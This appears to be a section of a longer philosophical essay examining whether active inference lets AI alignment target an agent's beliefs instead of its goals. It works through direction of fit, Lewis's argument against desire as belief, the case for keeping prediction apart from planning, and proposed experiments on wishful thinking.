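Some people who apply active inference to AI safety conclude that developers should try to align an AI system's beliefs, rather than its goals, with ours. An active inference agent replans constantly, so the future states in its plans are tentative predictions that it may abandon at the next step. If people and AI systems agreed on the facts, on scientific theories and on methods of reasoning, including ethics, they should arrive at the same predictions and plans. Shared methods matter most, because they make it possible to agree on the rest. Without them, an instruction such as "make everyone happy" is dangerous, because its meaning depends on a theory of what happiness is and on ethical views about how to achieve it.

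The last point is a good one, but the conclusion does not follow. Suppose an agent and its exact copy are in a place with enough food for one. They have the same beliefs and methods and, in a sense, the same goal, yet they have to compete. Supporters of aligning beliefs have accepted that their argument must account for game theory.

The example also shows how preferences differ from predictions. Each copy's preference distribution might give a probability of 95% to "I survive". These cannot both be correct forecasts, because at most one copy will survive and so the two probabilities cannot add up to more than one. If the copies share their evidence and reason well, they should agree on a forecast, perhaps 50% each, but their preferences will still conflict even when they agree on every fact. The conflict could be resolved if their shared methods of reasoning included ethics, for example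 if both believed they should draw lots and were willing to accept the result, but that would mean aligning their values as well as their forecasts.

### Belief, desire and direction of fit

Philosophers have argued about the same issue for much longer. *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (Thompson, 1998) summarises the standard illustration, which Elizabeth Anscombe gave. A shopper fills a basket from a list, while a detective follows and lists what is in the basket. If either list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket. Many philosophers conclude that beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's. Others, including Sobel and Copp (2001) in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject this as an account of how beliefs and desires differ.

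In the interview with Kulveit, Filan said that when perception is wrong, the error has to travel from the eye to the brain to change a belief, but when someone wants to pick up a cup, the error seems to have to travel from the brain to the hand. Kulveit replied that the calculation is similar in both cases. The higher levels make a rough prediction, the lower ones fill in the details down to single muscle fibres, and errors from the hand help correct its position. This explains how the same kind of system could handle both perception and action, but not how it determines whether to change the prediction or the world when the two don't match.

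On the Humean view, belief and desire are distinct states, and only desire can motivate action. The two are also independent, or as David Lewis wrote, "Any values can go with any credences". Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum review Humean objections to predictive processing in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. One, from Klein, concerns a person who expects to drink water when thirsty. This expectation can cause drinking only if it resists evidence. Otherwise, a person who stayed thirsty for a long time would learn that they do not drink. But if they learn that the water is contaminated, the expectation has to change at once. Building every such exception into the expectation in advance would be hopelessly complicated. Someone whose desires are separate from their beliefs could just come to prefer bottled drinks and leave their other beliefs unchanged.

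A hierarchy resolves part of this objection. If the fixed expectation is about being hydrated, the learned expectation of drinking tap water can change while the fixed one stays the same. The hierarchy does not help when the person's basic preferences should change too.

### Active inference models with separate desires

Other philosophers think that active inference already includes desires. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) distinguish active inference models of movement from models of decisions. Models of movement need not include desires, because ordinary psychology doesn't explain every muscle contraction by a desire either. Models of decisions must include them, and have terms for what an agent desires and how strongly, although the mathematics does not label these as desires. The paper illustrates this with simulations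 of an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons. The models can distinguish a drive to gain information from a drive to gain reward, while everyday talk of "wanting to leave" does not.

Junker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by separating two theories that often share a name. In the older theory, optimistic predictions cause action directly. In the newer one, which they trace to work by Friston and colleagues in 2015, an agent scores plans by expected free energy. The version of the paper in Junker's dissertation, *How We Think* (2025), gives the example of an agent that prefers seeing red but is in an entirely blue environment. The agent learns to expect blue but still prefers red, so its beliefs can differ from its preferences, as Hume's view requires.

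The separation between preferences and expectations can disappear again if the agent learns its preferences by counting how often outcomes occur, as the frozen lake agents did. Junker imagines such an agent in a restaurant, where ordering spaghetti a few times by chance leads it to always order spaghetti afterwards. Because the same events update its expectations and preferences in the same way, it could hardly come to like one dish while expecting another. People can dislike a dish after one bite, so they must learn what they like partly from something other than frequency.

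Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive processing can either explain the mind with a single kind of state and leave much of action unexplained, or explain more by accepting something that works like desire. Krupnik defends a middle position, in which desire is an inference from the agent's general emotional state to how precise its beliefs about particular plans should be. This makes desire a process within a hierarchy of beliefs, but it gives emotion a role that ordinary beliefs do not have. The disagreement with Humeans may therefore be partly about what to call a belief.

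### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Lewis attacked a different way of reducing desire to belief, which treats desiring something as believing that it would be good. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain the argument. It uses Jeffrey's decision theory, with a probability P(A) and a desirability V(A) for each proposition A, and scales desirability to lie between 0 and 1. The thesis says that for every A there is another proposition, Å, roughly "A is good", such that

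V(A) = P(Å)

for any rational agent. Lewis's simplest argument adds the assumption that learning A does not change how desirable A is. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) calls this assumption Invariance. If the thesis still holds after the agent learns A, then

P(Å) = V(A) = P(Å | A)

so whether A is good must be statistically independent of whether A is true. Bayesian learning can easily destroy this independence. Let A be "the museum opens on Sunday", and suppose the agent starts with the probabilities in the middle column and then learns only that A or Å is true.

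| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| It opens, and opening is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It opens, and opening is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It stays closed, and opening would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It stays closed, and opening would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the news, P(Å) and P(Å | A) are both 1/2. Afterwards, P(Å) is 2/3, while P(Å | A) is still 1/2. The desirability of opening would have to equal both numbers, which is impossible. Lewis concluded that the thesis was false, since he was unwilling to give up Bayesian learning.

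*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* replies that Invariance conflicts with Jeffrey's own theory, in which desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. If an agent has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 10, the expected value is 5, so news of a win adds 5. At a 90% chance the news adds only 1, and if the agent is already certain of winning, it adds nothing. (These values can be rescaled to fit between 0 and 1.) Plato's Socrates similarly said that nobody desires what they already have. The paper also refutes, without assuming Invariance, any version of the thesis with only two levels of goodness. It defends a version in which desire matches the expected degree of goodness, provided that the content of "A is good" may change with the agent's beliefs.

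Hájek and Pettit had already used a similar loophole. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's state of mind, Å can change when the agent learns something, and Lewis's proof no longer applies. Lewis thought this made the thesis too easy to satisfy, because one could pick whatever proposition happened to have the right probability. Hájek and Pettit reply that some established ethical theories make goodness depend on the agent in this way for independent reasons. Campbell (2017) argues in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that the proof relies on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests that an opponent of Hume could adopt causal decision theory, or argue that the refutation applies only to impossibly ideal agents.

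None of this directly settles whether goals can be predictions, because the view Lewis argues against connects wanting A with believing that A is *good*, whereas active inference connects it with believing that A will *happen*. But the idea of news value is a problem for the active inference view. If wanting something were just confidently expecting it, people would most want the things they were surest of getting, but in Jeffrey's theory certainty removes the desire.

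### Keeping prediction apart from planning

A practical version of this dispute, about how an agent should think, came up in the discussion of *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, a post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about coping with the prospect of catastrophe. Yudkowsky wrote that he stays sane partly by not writing an expectation of insanity into a kind of internal script that drives behaviour. A reader worried that this endorsed the view that people only predict their actions and then watch them happen, which Yudkowsky rejected. The human brain may reuse some of its predictive machinery to send control signals, but Yudkowsky regards this as an accident of bad design and considers prediction and planning very different kinds of cognitive work.

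The argument for keeping goals separate from forecasts is that, as the cold swimmer illustrated, a forecast distorted by a goal leads to worse plans. Suppose an architect's stone has a 40% chance of arriving late, a delay would cost 5 units, and a backup supplier costs 1. The expected loss without a backup is 2, so the architect should pay for one. If wanting the project to succeed leads the architect to estimate the chance of delay at only 10%, the expected loss seems to be 0.5 and the backup looks wasteful.

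Advocates of separation describe a stronger form of this mistake, in which people refuse to imagine any future that lacks what they want, and so miss dangers they could have foreseen. They advise simulating the future without favouring any outcome, choosing only the next action, and leaving later choices to a future self who will know more. They base this mainly on observing themselves and other people, not on experiments. Many of the artificial agents in the earlier cases follow the first part of this advice by keeping their model of the world's dynamics separate from their preferences.

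The difficulty is that an agent's future includes its own choices. One reply to Yudkowsky gives the example of writing a blog post. Whether to write for readers like Alice or readers like Bob depends on whether the post will contain a certain idea, and whether to include the idea depends on the readers, so each decision requires a prediction about the other. Suppose a post for Alice is worth 3 with the idea, a post for Bob is worth 2 without it, and the other combinations are worth nothing. A writer who sees a 30% chance of including the idea should write for Bob, because the expected value is 1.4, compared with 0.9 for Alice. They will then leave the idea out, which confirms the forecast. A writer who puts the chance at 50% should write for Alice, because the expected value is 1.5, compared with 1 for Bob, and will then include the idea. Both forecasts lead to consistent behaviour, but the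 second leads to a post worth 3 instead of 2.

In this small case, the writer can avoid the problem by comparing all four combinations directly. With 50 yes-or-no decisions there are about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, so a real writer has to predict most of the decisions while working on a few. The reply suggests that people alternate between treating the same question as a choice and as a forecast, and that more intelligence may not help, because a more intelligent agent is also harder to predict. The same problem arises when someone has to decide what to work on today before knowing whether they will carry out an ambitious or a modest version of a project.

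This is a good argument against complete separation, but it applies only to predictions that depend on the agent's own choices. The architect's forecast does not affect whether the stone arrives late, so there is no reason to let a wish influence the forecast.

### Wishful thinking as a test

Wishful thinking is judging something more likely because one wants it. A mind that used one state as both belief and desire should be prone to it, so the theory that minds work this way is testable. *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations* (Wiese, 2017) argues that active inference requires errors of this kind, because the brain starts a movement by predicting the sensations of having already made it.

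Simulated agents show the effect when their design mixes goals with forecasts, as Parr and Friston's optimistic agent did in the T-maze. These results confirm what the equations imply, but they are not evidence about people.

*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* reviews some human evidence on whether the same brain state represents both beliefs and desires. People can correct their reaching movements and speech midway, which counts strongly against a single state representing both at every level of the brain, though some levels might still combine them. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel strong urges to do things that they believe will have no effect.

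The paper also cites research on addiction, in which people feel compelled to take a drug they expect to be unrewarding. This shows that people can want a drug without expecting to enjoy it. But a predictive theory would identify wanting the drug with expecting to take it, and the research does not separate those two. So addiction is weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears.

Everyday overconfidence is hard to interpret as well. *Optimistic assumptions, longterm planning and cope* describes a person who tried three times to plan a solution to a puzzle, gave themselves about a 50% chance each time, and was surprised after each attempt by the mistakes they had made. Even if all three attempts failed, the estimates might have been accurate, since three attempts with a 50% chance of success will all fail about one time in eight. The person might also have been overconfident for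 reasons unrelated to what they wanted, such as not knowing how many kinds of mistake were possible.

A better test would use events that people cannot influence, because someone who wants to finish a project and will therefore work harder is right to think finishing more likely. For example, researchers could show people a shuffled deck that is half red and half black, promise a prize if the top card is red, and pay separately for accurate forecasts. If people multiplied their belief and preference distributions and rescaled the result, a preference for red over black of one natural-log unit would raise their forecast from 50% to 73%, and a preference of two units would raise it to 88%. If they kept the two distributions separate, their forecast would stay at 50% however large the prize.

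If people's forecasts about the card rose slightly as the prize grew, that would not prove that belief and desire are the same state, because people with separate states might still pay more attention to evidence they like. Ngo's account of identity predicts this selective attention. Researchers could test this prediction by offering people accurate feedback on a skill and checking whether those who identify most with the skill are the most likely to decline. If the forecasts did not change as the prize grew, optimistic prediction might still explain how people move their arms, but it would be a poor account of what they want.
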